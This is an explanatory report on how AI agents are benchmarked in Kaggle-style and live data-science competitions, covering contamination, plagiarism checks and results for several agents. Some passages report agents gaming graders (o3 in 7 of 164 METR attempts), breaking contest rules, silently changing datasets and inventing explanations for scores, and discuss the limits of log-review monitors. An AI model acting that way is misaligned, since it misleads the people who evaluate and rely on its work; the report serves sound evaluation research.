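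KompeteAI can look up ideas in Kaggle notebooks and research papers, though not solutions to the contest it is working on. Removing this retrieval lowered its score by almost the same number of points on the recent contests as on the old ones (2.4 against 2.5). The relative loss was 17 per cent on the recent contests and only 5 per cent on the old ones, mainly because the recent scores were so much lower to begin with. The difference in percentages is therefore weak evidence that the model already knew what it needed for the old contests.

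A researcher could isolate the effect of memory by comparing an older and a newer model on contests that finished before either was trained and on contests that finished between their training dates. The newer model will usually do better on both. If its lead were much larger on the contests that only it could have seen, memory would be the likely reason. Kompete-bench's results don't include this comparison. They also come from agents built mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model by current standards, so they are a poor guide to how today's agents would do on new contests.

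### Checking for copied code

MLE-bench's plagiarism check uses Dolos, a tool for finding plagiarism in students' code, to compare an agent's program with the contest's top 50 Kaggle notebooks. Dolos converts each program into a sequence of general symbols, so renaming a variable makes no difference. It then takes stretches of 23 symbols from each program and calculates the fraction that the two programs share. Chan and colleagues disqualify a program that scores above 60 per cent, pending a human review.

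They ran the check on the medal-winning submissions from their 2024 experiments and found no plagiarism. No submission from GPT-4o or o1-preview in AIDE was more than 60 per cent similar to any of the notebooks.

The threshold has to be fairly high because even programs written independently for the same contest resemble each other. They load the same files, call the same libraries and write predictions in the same format. If an agent copied a winner's model and training code but wrote everything else itself, its program might score around 50 per cent and pass. The check also can't find copies of solutions outside the 50 notebooks, such as those that winners put on GitHub.

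Reused strategy is a bigger gap. Suppose a winner posts that the key was to train on a certain outside dataset, relabel the noisy examples and average five networks. An agent that remembers the post can implement the same strategy in new code, and Dolos won't flag it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of reuse is hard to detect.

### When a remembered method counts as expertise

It isn't obvious that an agent should be penalised for remembering a winning method. Kaggle winners have usually read many accounts of earlier wins, and part of their skill is knowing what worked on similar problems. Nobody calls a human competitor contaminated for knowing that boosted decision trees do well on tabular data. People who hire data scientists or run agents also want them to use the best known method instead of rediscovering it.

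*AgentGA* (2026), which tests an agent on old Kaggle contests, takes a similar position. It acknowledges that its models may have seen discussions of leaks, useful features or complete solutions, and says its results should be read as the performance of a system with that public knowledge, not as a measure of solving each task from scratch. Comparisons between agents that use the same model remain reasonably fair, because both could draw on the same memorised material. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, similarly allows agents to reuse public methods and code but treats recovering hidden answers as an exploit.

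The objection to this view is that the human teams in an old contest competed before the winner had written an account of it, so an agent that remembers the account and finishes tenth has not matched the team that came tenth. The definition that Chan and colleagues borrow from earlier research also counts a score as contaminated if it is inflated and doesn't generalise. The exact weights for combining five models in one contest wouldn't help on the next, unlike a general lesson about noisy labels.

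Which view is right depends on what someone wants to conclude from the medal. Remembering a contest's solution is contamination if the claim is that the agent performs at the level of a silver medallist, even though the same memory might be useful at work. The memory matters less for claims about how well the agent would handle a company's routine prediction problems, because many of those problems resemble old Kaggle contests. It matters most for claims about new research, where no winner has posted a solution.

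Web search makes the distinction harder to maintain, because an agent can find the winner's post during the run. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate kind of contamination, which can affect even a model that never saw the benchmark in training. Chan and colleagues ban agents from looking up solutions and ask developers to disclose whether an agent had internet access and whether its prompts contained partial or complete solutions. Kulibaba and colleagues blocked their agent from retrieving solutions to the contest it was attempting. If a team doesn't describe such a filter, readers can't tell which kind of help the web search provided.

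### Log reviews and agents that game the grader

MLE-bench's other check is for rule-breaking during a run. A language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the agent's logs and code to judge whether the agent wrote its predictions by hand without training a model, called an outside language model for help, or tried to reach data or code it wasn't allowed to use.

Chan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to run this review on every medal-winning submission. It flagged 14.1 per cent of o1-preview's as handwritten and 11.8 per cent of Llama 3.1's for trying to reach unauthorised resources. People then examined the flagged cases and judged them all to be false alarms from an overly cautious model.

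A high rate of false alarms is tolerable if people check each one. Missed violations matter more, and Chan and colleagues didn't measure how often the reviewer missed them. They could have planted known violations in some logs and counted how many the reviewer caught. A review of logs also can't detect memorised solutions, because a method the model remembers looks the same in a log as one it has just devised.

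*OWE-Bench* uses a stricter procedure in which language models read every trial, including unsuccessful ones, and people check each finding against the agent's commands, the instructions and the grading program. An exploit counts even if the agent later reversed it or something blocked it. The audit doesn't rely on what the agent wrote about its intentions, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. *OWE-Bench* publishes its 11 borderline cases separately, so readers can disagree with the count.

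By 2026, reviews of competition agents were finding real violations, as Li and colleagues did when they screened Praxist and Claude Code. Most teams on the public leaderboard report no comparable screening.

According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the research organisation METR found similar behaviour on a related set of tasks, where OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 7 of 164 attempts. Counting those attempts would have put o3's score well beyond that of human experts. Such attempts distort a medal rate less, because even a perfect score earns only one medal. Seven false medals in 164 attempts would raise the rate by at most 4.3 percentage points.

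*Identical Runs, Different Results* also distinguishes breaking a task's data rules from contaminating its test. If an agent trains on a file reserved for evaluation, its score on that file is worthless, but the final grade is still valid as long as it comes from other data that the agent never saw. In MLE-bench, an agent that trains on its own validation data mostly hurts its own chances, because it loses its only guide to which program to submit. Access to the hidden answers is far more serious, because the benchmark has no second test set that would expose the false medal.

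## Late submissions scored on the original hidden test data

Kaggle still scores new entries to many of its competitions after the deadline, and any organiser that has kept the answers can do the same. A late submission can't change the official result, but its score shows where it would have placed on the final leaderboard.

Late submissions are scored on the same examples as the human teams' entries, so researchers don't need to rebuild the test set. They don't have to worry about whether three kidney images are easier than ten, or whether a preparation script left the answers in the supplied files. The organiser also keeps the answers, so a scaffold can't grade every candidate program on the developer's own machine.

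A scaffold can still get test scores from the organiser, though, because Kaggle returns both the public and private scores of a late entry once a contest has closed. A researcher who submits 50 files and reports the best private rank has used information that no competitor had. The rule for choosing the final entry therefore matters as much here as on MLE-bench.

Late submission also does not reduce the advantages agents get from newer tools and memorized solutions, and the researcher still chooses which contests to enter.

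### Three DrivenData competitions

DrivenData runs competitions on problems of public interest. Clark reports in *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* that the company tested two general coding agents on its own leaderboards, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 Codex. The post dates from December 2025 at the earliest, because OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that month. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex.

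Clark shows results from three competitions. In Conser-vision, entrants identify the species of animal in wildlife camera photos. In Flu Shot Learning, they use tabular data to predict who was vaccinated against H1N1 and seasonal flu. In Goodnight Moon, they score audio recordings of young children doing literacy exercises. The first two are practice competitions, and the third was a recent one with prizes.

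The tests imitated a user who knows nothing about data science and only a little about AI agents. Each agent had 24 hours and a single mid-level consumer GPU. It got the data, documentation and benchmark notebook that DrivenData gives all its competitors, and it could install any software. The staff gave no advice on modelling, and when an agent stopped, they usually just typed "Continue".

| Competition | Agent | Final rank | Best rank | Final progress to first | Best progress to first |
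|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conser-vision (573 entries) | Claude Code | 51st | 20th | 45% | 60% |
| | Codex | 20th | 11th | 62% | 75% |
| Flu Shot Learning (2,277) | Claude Code | 251st | 251st | 93% | 93% |
| | Codex | 297th | 297th | 92% | 92% |
| Goodnight Moon (37) | Claude Code | 33rd | 19th | −25% | 42% |
| | Codex | 19th | 12th | 46% | 52% |

The final rank is that of the submission the agent chose, and the best rank is that of its highest-scoring submission on the hidden data. Progress to first is 0 per cent for the benchmark notebook and 100 per cent for the winner. Claude Code scored −25 per cent on Goodnight Moon because, after 24 hours of work, it chose a submission worse than the simple example it had started with, although it had already produced one that would have come 19th.

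In Flu Shot Learning, by contrast, both agents covered more than 90 per cent of the distance to the winner but still finished behind about 250 or 300 others. Clark's explanation is that scores are close to the limit of what anyone can predict from the data, so the top scores are very close together.

If Kaggle's medal rules applied to these DrivenData ranks, Codex would have won silver on Conser-vision and Claude Code would have won bronze, one place short of silver. Neither would have won a medal in the other two contests, where the last bronze would have gone to 227th and 14th place. If the agents had always chosen their best submission, Codex would have won one gold and one bronze.

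### Overfitting and short training runs

The gaps between final and best ranks come mostly from agents trusting their own validation scores, which become less reliable as an agent tries more programs. Codex produced 62 submissions for Goodnight Moon alone. Clark found that agents overfitted more than in DrivenData's earlier tests. The problem also appeared in an earlier small trial described in *benchmarking llm agents on kaggle competitions*, a post on the forum LessWrong. ChatGPT reached the 71st percentile in that trial and then made its solution worse with the next revision.

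In its run on Conser-vision, for example, Claude Code planned to use five-way cross-validation, which means training five models, each with a different fifth of the data held back, and averaging their scores. It created the splits but never ran the procedure, and judged its models on a single split instead.

Clark offers the best ranks as a guide to how agents might do without overfitting. They probably overstate how well agents would do, because the best test score among 62 submissions is partly due to luck.

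Clark suspects that Claude Code skipped the cross-validation because it would have taken too long. Both agents avoided long training runs, often any over 15 minutes, even after DrivenData removed the scaffold's time limits. Leading human competitors often train models for several days. Short runs let an agent try many ideas, but it then chooses settings that suit short runs.

Without a target, an agent might also stop after training a couple of models, so the prompt included a score described as possible and an instruction not to give up before reaching it. An impossible target worked as well as a realistic one.

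In a separate test, Codex worked on Goodnight Moon for nine days instead of one. Its progress to first rose from 52 to 66 per cent and its rank from 12th to 7th, which would raise its medal from bronze to silver under Kaggle's rules. But the one-day figures are the best results from that run, not the final ones, so the comparison seems to be between two submissions picked with hindsight. A nine-day run also gives more submissions to pick from. Some of the gain is probably real, since audio models benefit from long training, but the test doesn't show which submission Codex would have chosen itself.

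Clark concludes that agents have essentially solved "the 80% solution" and that the last 20 per cent still requires people. This is fair as a figure of speech, but as a measurement it holds for only one of the three contests, because Codex's final submissions averaged 67 per cent and Claude Code's 38. DrivenData sells competitions, so it has a reason to believe that human competitors are still needed, but its leaderboards support that belief here.

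The sample is very small. Clark calls the results a selection from many trials and says that a single session can end in the top 2 per cent or the top 50 per cent. The post doesn't give the spread for each contest, and it leaves out Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Pro, which did much worse. It also mentions no rule against looking up old solutions, which matters most for the two practice contests. Both agents did worst in the recent prize contest. This may be because memory helped them in the others, but audio is also harder to work with than a table.

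### How Agent K enters a contest

Agent K, from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and University College London, was tested in the same way on a much larger scale. Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues presented the first version in *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level* in November 2024, a month after MLE-bench appeared. They later revised the paper and retitled it *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance*, adding results from a contest that ended in June 2025.

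The agent starts with only a competition's web address. It downloads the data, summarises the competition's pages and works out whether the data is tables, images, text or a mixture. It then writes code to arrange the data in a standard form, compute the metric and format the submission. General tests check each step, for example that every listed image exists, and the agent rewrites whatever fails.

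For tabular contests, the revised Agent K calls an automated tool that tunes and blends boosted decision trees. For images and text, it writes neural networks, and the scaffold searches for a good learning rate, trains the model on five different splits and averages the predictions. Grosnit and colleagues acknowledge that the agent doesn't code the scaffold's steps itself. Some of its success therefore reflects experienced engineers' knowledge of Kaggle. In a second stage, the agent searches over complete programs, as AIDE does, guided by summaries of its earlier solutions.

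Both versions use Qwen2.5-72B, an open model that was modest even in 2024. The revised agent had one V100 GPU and two attempts at each contest. It had up to two days for each tabular contest and up to four days for each of the others.

The rule for Agent K's final rank closely follows Kaggle's own. The researchers take the entries with the best public scores, up to the number the contest allowed, and use the best private score among them. This is fairer than Clark's best rank because the researchers choose the entries without using private scores. It also lets the agent learn from public scores, as the human competitors did.

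### The "Grandmaster" claim

The first paper reported six gold, three silver and seven bronze medals in 65 competitions, and described this as Kaggle Grandmaster level. Grandmaster is Kaggle's highest rank and requires five gold medals. NVIDIA says about 300 of the site's 19 million members hold it.

These are the six contests where Agent K's score would have earned gold:

| Contest | Type of data | Teams |
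|---|---|---|
| Playground Series, season 3, episode 9 | tables | 765 |
| Playground Series, season 3, episode 15 | tables | 693 |
| Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews | text | 860 |
| World Championship 2023 Embryo Classification | images | 111 |
| Sign Language Image Classification | images | 41 |
| "sbu-ai-finalproject" | text | 37 |

Kaggle awards medals in its featured and research competitions, and none of these six is either kind. Three are practice contests and three are small community contests, one of which, judging by its name, was a final project for a course. Winning all six would not have earned a person any gold medals or progress toward the Grandmaster title.

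Grosnit and colleagues explain in a footnote that they added the word "level" because they were counting community and playground contests, which offered no medals. They also awarded imaginary medals to the human competitors in these contests, which makes the comparison more even. By that count, among people who entered at least three of the same contests as Agent K, it won gold at a higher rate than 14 per cent, a lower rate than 6 per cent and the same rate as the other 80 per cent. But people may have tried less hard when no medals were at stake, and awarding medals afterwards doesn't correct for that.

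The paper's own skill ratings support the same conclusion. Agent K's rating of 1542 was higher than those of 63 per cent of 5,856 human competitors, and it fell in the middle half of the Grandmasters' ratings. At least a quarter of the Grandmasters in the comparison therefore rated below an agent that was only somewhat better than average. It is far more likely that these contests are a poor test of what earned Grandmasters their title than that Grandmasters are much less skilled than it suggests.

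The revised paper drops the claim and separates real medal contests from the rest:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Contests | 65 | 81 |
| Gold, silver and bronze | 6, 3 and 7 | 9, 8 and 12 |
| Of these, in contests that awarded medals | no golds | 4, 4 and 0 |
| Skill rating | 1542 | 1694 |
| Human competitors beaten | 63% of 5,856 | 82% of 7,311 |
| Level claimed | Grandmaster | just above the median Master |

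The new claim is more modest than the old one, since Master is the rank below Grandmaster, but the results behind it are better. Four golds in contests that award medals is a strong result for an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B, although a Grandmaster needs five.

### Later tools and remembered solutions

One of the four golds came in Give Me Some Credit, a 2011 contest on predicting which borrowers would get into financial difficulty. Agent K's tabular tool blends models from XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three popular libraries for boosted decision trees, none of which existed in 2011.

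Grosnit and colleagues checked how much this kind of advantage mattered by removing every submission that used a model released after its contest had ended. Agent K kept 19 of its 29 medals: seven in image contests, six in text contests and six in tabular-data contests. So about a third of the medals depended on newer models. The real share could be smaller, because an agent restricted to older models from the start might have won some of those medals another way. It could also be larger, because the check doesn't remove the language model's knowledge of good practice developed since the contest.

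The evidence on memorised solutions is weaker. The revised paper argues that copying is unlikely because the agent has to adapt its solutions over many steps. It also cites two playground contests that ended after Qwen2.5's training data did, in which Agent K beat more than 88 per cent of competitors. These results show that the agent can do well without having seen the solutions. But they are weak evidence against memorisation in the contests from 2011 to 2014 where it earned golds, because people have been discussing those contests online for a decade.

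The paper also concedes that the same percentile is harder to reach in a contest with many Grandmasters, and that its set of contests leaves out Kaggle's newer formats. These include the ARC Prize, where entrants write programs to solve abstract visual puzzles, and contests where entrants submit agents instead of predictions. Agent K would need substantial changes to enter these contests.

Another experiment tested the agent's design by comparing an AIDE-style agent with one that started from Agent K's summaries. Both had the same model and the same total time. The AIDE-style agent finished about five percentile points behind, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). This experiment doesn't show that the design produced the medals, though the paper's theory of how people learn from experience may have inspired it.

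### Original and rebuilt test sets compared

Agent K's first version won medals in 25 per cent of its contests. A month earlier, OpenAI's o1-preview, a much stronger model than Agent K's, had won medals in 16.9 per cent of attempts on MLE-bench, and the open model Llama 3.1 405B in 3.0 per cent. Agent K's higher rate on the original data is the opposite of what one would expect if rebuilt test sets inflated agents' scores.

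Some of the difference comes from how failures are counted. The 65 contests are those, out of a pool of 79, in which Agent K managed to set up the task and make a submission. Under MLE-bench's rules, the other 14 would count as attempts without a medal, lowering Agent K's rate to 20 per cent.

The choice of contests probably explains much of the rest. More than half of Agent K's contests are tabular, many come from the playground series, and some are community contests, which MLE-bench excludes. Five of the 65 are also in MLE-bench Lite. Agent K won one bronze medal in these, for telling dogs from cats, and finished below the human median in the other four, on dog breeds, leaves, plant disease and cancer in tissue scans. Five contests are too few for a reliable rate, but Agent K's results in them don't suggest that it was better than the MLE-bench agents of the time.

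Together AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in a simple scaffold on an easy and a hard set of contests, with ten hours per contest, and compared the results with the original private leaderboards. The same agent beat the human median 75 per cent of the time on the easy set but only 14.3 per cent of the time on the hard set, where it won medals 4.8 per cent of the time.

That last figure is far below the medal rates teams reported on MLE-bench in late 2025. R&D-Agent with GPT-5, for example, won medals in about 22 per cent of the high-complexity contests. But R&D-Agent is a more elaborate scaffold, and the two sets of hard contests are different, so the gap can't be attributed to the test data.

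DrivenData's results look lower too. Under Kaggle's rules, the final submissions would have won two medals in six attempts, while the best agents on MLE-bench won medals in 56 to 61 per cent of attempts around the turn of 2026. But with only three contests, the standard error from the choice of contests is about 27 percentage points, so the two results are compatible. Those MLE-bench agents were also built specifically for this kind of work, whereas Clark deliberately added no scaffolding to Claude Code and Codex.

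Only Kulibaba and colleagues compare the same agents on the same contests. Their agents won fewer medals on Kaggle's original test data than on the rebuilt test data, which suggests that rebuilding makes medals somewhat easier to win, but the test was small and used agents from 2025. Submitting a 2026 agent's MLE-bench solutions to Kaggle as late entries, where Kaggle still accepts them, would show how much medal rates of 60 to 80 per cent depend on the rebuilt data.

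## Agents in live competitions

A late submission is scored on the original test data, but the competition has already ended. In a live competition, which is still accepting official entries, nobody has published the winning solution yet and the agent's rivals can use the same tools. The autonomous agent CoMind has entered several live competitions. Skilled competitors have also done well in live competitions while agents wrote their code, but those results should be treated separately because a person made the main decisions.

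### How a live contest differs from an archived one

Compared with a live contest, an archived test such as MLE-bench helps the agent in some ways and hinders it in others:

| Condition | On MLE-bench | In a live contest | Effect on the MLE-bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and pretrained models | anything released since the contest | the same for all teams | raises it |
| Winning solutions | may be in the model's training data | not yet written | raises it |
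| Rivals | a fixed list of scores | can respond and improve | raises it |
| Time | usually 24 hours | weeks or months | lowers it |
| Public scores | none | several a day | lowers it |
| Forum and shared notebooks | closed | open | lowers it |
| Test data | usually rebuilt | original | uncertain |

Whether an agent's advantages over the original competitors outweigh its disadvantages depends on the contest. Newer methods probably outweigh everything else in a contest from 2012, but they help an agent little in one from 2024, where it may lose more from the short time limit and the closed forum.

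Public scores rank the teams and also help them detect faulty validation data. If several changes each raise a competitor's validation score but lower the public score, the validation data is probably leaking or unlike the test data. An MLE-bench agent sees no public scores, so it can't detect the fault this way.

Access to the competition forum can matter just as much. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* describes a contest in which 4,000 teams tried to improve the reasoning of one of the company's language models. They wrote over 1,000 discussion posts, and many of the best ideas came from competitors comparing their failures in public. An agent tested on MLE-bench has no such discussion to draw on, so it has to find good ideas itself.

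### The technology gap in one old contest

In the 2012 competition Detecting Insults in Social Commentary, competitors received a few thousand online comments and had to predict which ones were insulting. With the tools of the time, a program had to learn to recognize insults mostly from those comments, typically by counting words and sequences of letters. Six years later, Google released BERT, a language model already trained on Wikipedia and thousands of books.

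An agent can now download a model like BERT and adapt it to the comments within minutes. This helps explain why 17 of 18 submissions in Ko and colleagues' experiment earned gold in this contest, even though a fairly small model wrote the code. If Kaggle ran the contest today, every serious team would start from a pretrained model, so using one would give an agent no advantage.

Chan and colleagues plot their agents' results on individual MLE-bench contests against the contests' dates. This plot can't isolate the effect of the technology gap, because the older contests also tend to be simpler. All 15 high-complexity contests date from 2019 or later, while about two-thirds of the 22 low-complexity ones began before then. If agents do worse on recent contests, it could be because the problems are harder, or because the agents remember less about contests that people have had less time to discuss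 online.

A cleaner test would run the same agent twice on an old contest, once with current tools and once with only the libraries and pretrained models that existed at the time. Agent K's developers came close to this when they discounted about a third of its medals because they relied on later models.

### CoMind and its simulated Kaggle community

*CoMind* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces MLE-Live, a test environment that adds 12,951 forum discussions and 15,733 public notebooks to the 75 archived contests in MLE-bench. These come with information such as votes, public scores and the authors' Kaggle ranks. All of the material dates from before each contest's deadline, which excludes the write-ups that winners post afterwards. The cutoff can't remove anything the language model memorized from those write-ups during training.

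The amount of help varies a great deal. The leaf-classification contest has 803 notebooks, while seven contests, including the one on insults, have none.

Reopening the forum also creates a new way for test data to leak. MLE-bench usually takes its test data from the original training data, so a model that a competitor shared years ago may have been trained on examples now used for testing. Li and colleagues therefore let CoMind read other people's code from the archived contests but restricted its access to the datasets and trained models those people had shared.

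CoMind works in rounds and divides the work among several kinds of agent:

1. The Coordinator picks promising notebooks and datasets from the community.
2. The Analyzer scores each one from 0 to 10 for novelty, feasibility, effectiveness and efficiency, and notes its strengths and weaknesses.
3. The Idea Proposer uses these reports and a record of earlier ideas to suggest new approaches, then keeps the most promising.
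4. The Coordinator turns the ideas into detailed plans, and four Coding Agents write and test programs in parallel.
5. The Evaluator scores their predictions on held-back data whose labels the Coding Agents never see.

The Coordinator then adds the successful programs to the pool of notebooks so the next round can build on them. The hidden validation labels resemble those in Meta's AIRA2, but Li and colleagues didn't test how much the labels contribute.

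CoMind, using OpenAI's o4-mini with one GPU and 24 hours per contest, won medals in 36.0 per cent of the archived contests, at an average cost of about $32 per contest. It won 27 medals in total, with 13 in low-complexity contests, nine in medium and five in high. The rate in each tier corresponds to a whole number of medals, which suggests a single run per contest. The next-best agent in the comparison, Neo, averaged 34.2 per cent, or between one and two fewer medals, and a lead this small could be luck. The comparison is also uneven, because CoMind's method depends on reading other people's solutions, which MLE-bench's rules forbid agents to look up.

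A smaller experiment tests the value of the notebooks more directly. Li and colleagues ran CoMind and three versions of AIDE on 20 contests from MLE-bench Lite, with o4-mini and five hours for each contest:

| Agent | Human competitors beaten (%) |
|---|---|
| CoMind | 66.8 |
| AIDE | 51.2 |
| AIDE, able to look up popular posts and notebooks | 51.0 |
| AIDE, given the notebook with the most votes | 46.9 |

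Access to other people's work did not raise AIDE's average. In the three text-classification contests, giving AIDE the most popular notebook cut the share of competitors it beat from 61 to 16 per cent. Li and colleagues still see a benefit, because both versions with outside help beat plain AIDE on most other measures. They also report that CoMind did much worse without the public material. Notebooks probably help an agent that can judge and combine them, but an agent that is just given a popular one may do better without it.

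### CoMind's eight live contests

Li and colleagues then entered CoMind in eight contests that were still running. They say the contests covered tables, text, images and video. CoMind chose its own methods and wrote the code, and the team submitted CoMind's prediction files to Kaggle. The last column shows the medal that each rank would earn under Kaggle's rules, whether or not the contest awarded medals.

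| Contest | Rank | Teams | Top % | Medal level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground Series, season 5, episode 9 | 4th | 1,966 | 0.2 | gold |
| Impostor Hunt (spotting fake texts) | 26th | 1,037 | 2.5 | silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm (brain scans) | 35th | 788 | 4.4 | silver |
| MABe (animal behaviour) | 3rd | 51 | 5.9 | gold |
| China Real Estate | 43rd | 437 | 9.8 | silver |
| ARIEL 2025 (atmospheres of distant planets) | 90th | 827 | 10.9 | bronze |
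| Diamond Price | 8th | 67 | 11.9 | silver |
| DIG4BIO (chemical analysis with light) | 22nd | 167 | 13.2 | silver |

On average, CoMind beat 92.6 per cent of competitors. These results are good evidence that it didn't rely on memorised solutions, because o4-mini came out in April 2025 and can't have trained on winners' accounts of contests that were still running that September.

The agent won medals in 36 per cent of archived contests but reached medal level in all eight live ones. If its chance of a medal had also been 36 per cent in each live contest, it would have done this only about once in 3,500 tries ($0.36^8 \approx 0.0003$), so the live contests must have been easier in some way.

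One likely reason is that some of the contests were small. Three of the eight had fewer than 250 teams, so 40 per cent of their places counted as medal level. An entry picked at random from each of the eight leaderboards would have reached medal level about a quarter of the time. The live contests may also have posed easier problems. And CoMind could presumably make fuller use of shared datasets and models, since there was no rebuilt test set whose answers they might contain.

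The ranks were also provisional, because they came from public leaderboards and other teams could still overtake CoMind. The MABe rank appears to have been recorded early in the contest, because there were only 51 teams and contests with substantial prizes usually attract hundreds.

The choice of contests also makes a difference. The first version of *Towards Community-Driven Agents for Machine Learning Engineering* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported four live contests, none of them among the later eight, in which CoMind beat 79.2 per cent of competitors on average. The average across all 12 contests is about 88 per cent. CoMind changed between the two versions, and the first had a five-hour limit in its benchmark tests, so the later agent may simply have been better.

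The most important caveat is that CoMind's ranks partly reflect other people's work. CoMind scored higher than the best public notebook in five of the eight contests. In the other three, submitting that notebook unchanged would have scored at least as well. One of these was Impostor Hunt, where copying the notebook would have been enough to match CoMind's rank in the top 2.5 per cent. The improvement over the best public notebook would measure what CoMind added better than the share of people it beat.

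Li and colleagues say CoMind struggled in Impostor Hunt partly because the dataset was so small that the Evaluator could hold back only ten examples. Within seven hours, CoMind was getting all ten right. A program that is 90 per cent accurate would do that about 35 per cent of the time, so CoMind couldn't tell good programs from excellent ones. They add that votes on notebooks were a poor guide to quality, because many popular notebooks only combined or reused the output of stronger solutions.

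By comparison, KompeteAI, which could not retrieve solutions to the contest it was attempting, beat only 14 per cent of competitors in Kompete-bench's recent contests. The two agents entered different contests and had different time limits, but access to competitors' notebooks may explain much of the gap.

### People who direct agents

In NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* (2026), Chris Deotte, a Kaggle Grandmaster at the company, describes how he won a Playground contest in March 2026 on predicting which customers would leave a telephone company. GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more than 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments. The winning entry combined 150 of the resulting models.

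Deotte guided the agents through a routine that he and other Grandmasters already used: exploring the data, building simple models, creating new input columns and combining the best models. The agents split the training data into several parts and had each model make predictions for the part it had not trained on. Another model could then learn from these predictions which models to trust for which customers, a technique called stacking. Deotte's stack had four levels.

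The agents' main contribution was probably speed. A person can use stacking without an agent, but writing 850 experiments by hand would take far longer than the month a Playground contest lasts. Deotte knew from experience which experiments were worth running, and the result doesn't show where the three models would have finished alone. The contest awarded no medals. NVIDIA sells the chips and software that made the experiments fast, so it has a commercial reason to publicise the win.

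Directing the agent took a lot of human work in another 2026 contest, which involved translating 4,000-year-old Akkadian tablets into English. *I Stopped Coding for 11 Weeks*, by a competitor who writes as darragh, reports that he and a teammate, Raja Biswas, finished third out of 3,000. Claude Code wrote all of darragh's code, but he sent 10,593 messages, or 153 a day, and received about 267,000. These counts include some other projects.

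He decided what data to extract, which sources to trust, when to retrain the models and what to try next. The agent could carry out these decisions quickly but made poor ones on its own. For example, it chose a text-matching library that was 100 times slower than the alternative, and it assumed text-cleaning rules that failed in unusual cases. He eventually wrote 681 lines of standing instructions, partly to prevent such mistakes.

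On the forum, darragh had the agent search the organisers' comments for rulings on format, including how to mark gaps where a tablet was broken. Getting these markers right raised the team's score by two points and put it in the top 20. A test built from archived competitions would either deny the agent access to the forum or exclude this contest because its description was incomplete.

Andrey Lukyanenko's team won a silver medal in a three-month contest on predicting the geology around oil and gas wells, finishing 93rd out of more than 6,000 teams. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, he says that agents wrote essentially all of his code while he chose what to try. He often used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find papers and possible approaches. Claude Code did most of the programming and ran the experiments, but he used Codex more and more towards the end.

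The agents made basic errors that could have ruined the entry. Claude kept writing code that worked only for the three test wells it could see, although Kaggle replaces these with a hidden set when it runs the code. Agents also let information leak between training and validation data and changed datasets without reporting it. When a score changed, they sometimes invented a confident explanation.

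These errors are dangerous because the code still runs and the reported score may even improve. Lukyanenko noticed them, but an agent working alone might have built on them for days. A silver medal for a team like his therefore can't be credited to Claude Code alone.

The three accounts also come from people who did well, and competitors who used the same agents but ranked low are less likely to publish a post. None of the accounts includes a comparable entry without agents, so it is unclear how many places the agents gained. The accounts do show that agents can do nearly all of the programming in a top entry when an expert checks the work.

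### Autonomous agents in live programming contests

Programming contests offer clearer examples of agents competing alone under the same conditions as people. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, runs heuristic contests, in which nobody can find the perfect answer and programs compete for the best score. These contests resemble Kaggle more than contests with right and wrong answers do, although they have no dataset to learn from.

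An OpenAI model worked by itself for ten hours and came second at AtCoder's 2025 heuristic world finals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* (Aliyeva, 2026) reports that ALE-Agent, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, later won a regular four-hour heuristic contest against 804 participants. The agent used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the attempt cost about $1,300.

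In 2026, an OpenAI system competed in an exhibition match at the finals for exact algorithms, which OpenAI sponsored. It solved all five problems, including two that nobody else solved, and scored 8,300 points, while the best human finalist scored 4,300. The system had no internet access, and the problems were new, so it could not have looked up or memorised the solutions.

These results make it harder to argue that agents do well only on old problems they have already seen. But winning at AtCoder is weak evidence about how an agent would do in a live Kaggle contest on medical scans. A program for an AtCoder problem runs in seconds, so an agent can test many ideas during the contest, whereas training a large model on medical scans may take a day, and its validation score may still be misleading.

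### Rules on agents

Kaggle evidently accepts entries that agents helped to write. The title of Deotte's winning write-up on the site names all three models. NVIDIA has released a plugin that lets an agent research a Kaggle competition, study earlier winners' write-ups, reproduce notebooks and submit entries.

Contest rules can limit what an entry contains and what it can access, no matter how the team writes its code. In NVIDIA's reasoning contest, teams could submit only a small add-on to a fixed language model, and the entry had no internet access during scoring.

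Some successful live entries used methods that would break MLE-bench's ban on help from outside language models. Deotte used models from three companies together, and darragh used Gemini to check translations and judge the quality of new data.

Kaggle may also change what it asks competitors to do. *Agent 時代の Kaggle 展望* (roughly, "The outlook for Kaggle in the age of agents"; Ishihara, 2026) quotes Kaggle's Meg Risdal calling for "competitions, but for models and agents". Ishihara expects simulation contests, where entries act in a simulated world such as a game, to become standard, and companies to stop bringing Kaggle the problems they can handle themselves. If he is right, future contests will have less in common with the archived ones in MLE-bench, which excludes contests where entries play against each other.

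### What happens to the human reference

An advantage of a live leaderboard is that everyone on it has current tools. But those tools include agents, so an agent that beats 90 per cent of the entries may not have beaten 90 per cent of people working without AI.

An agent's percentile rank in a live competition can fall without the agent getting any worse. Suppose its score would place it 100th in a contest with 1,000 human teams, giving it a percentile rank of 90. If 300 of the teams below it start using agents and overtake it, the same score would place it 400th, and its percentile rank would fall to 60. Its percentile rank against an archived leaderboard would still be 90, but it would be compared with people who had older tools.

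Agents could also have the opposite effect on percentile ranks by making it easy for beginners to submit weak entries. A change in an agent's live percentile rank from one year to the next could therefore reflect its own progress, stronger rivals or more weak entries.

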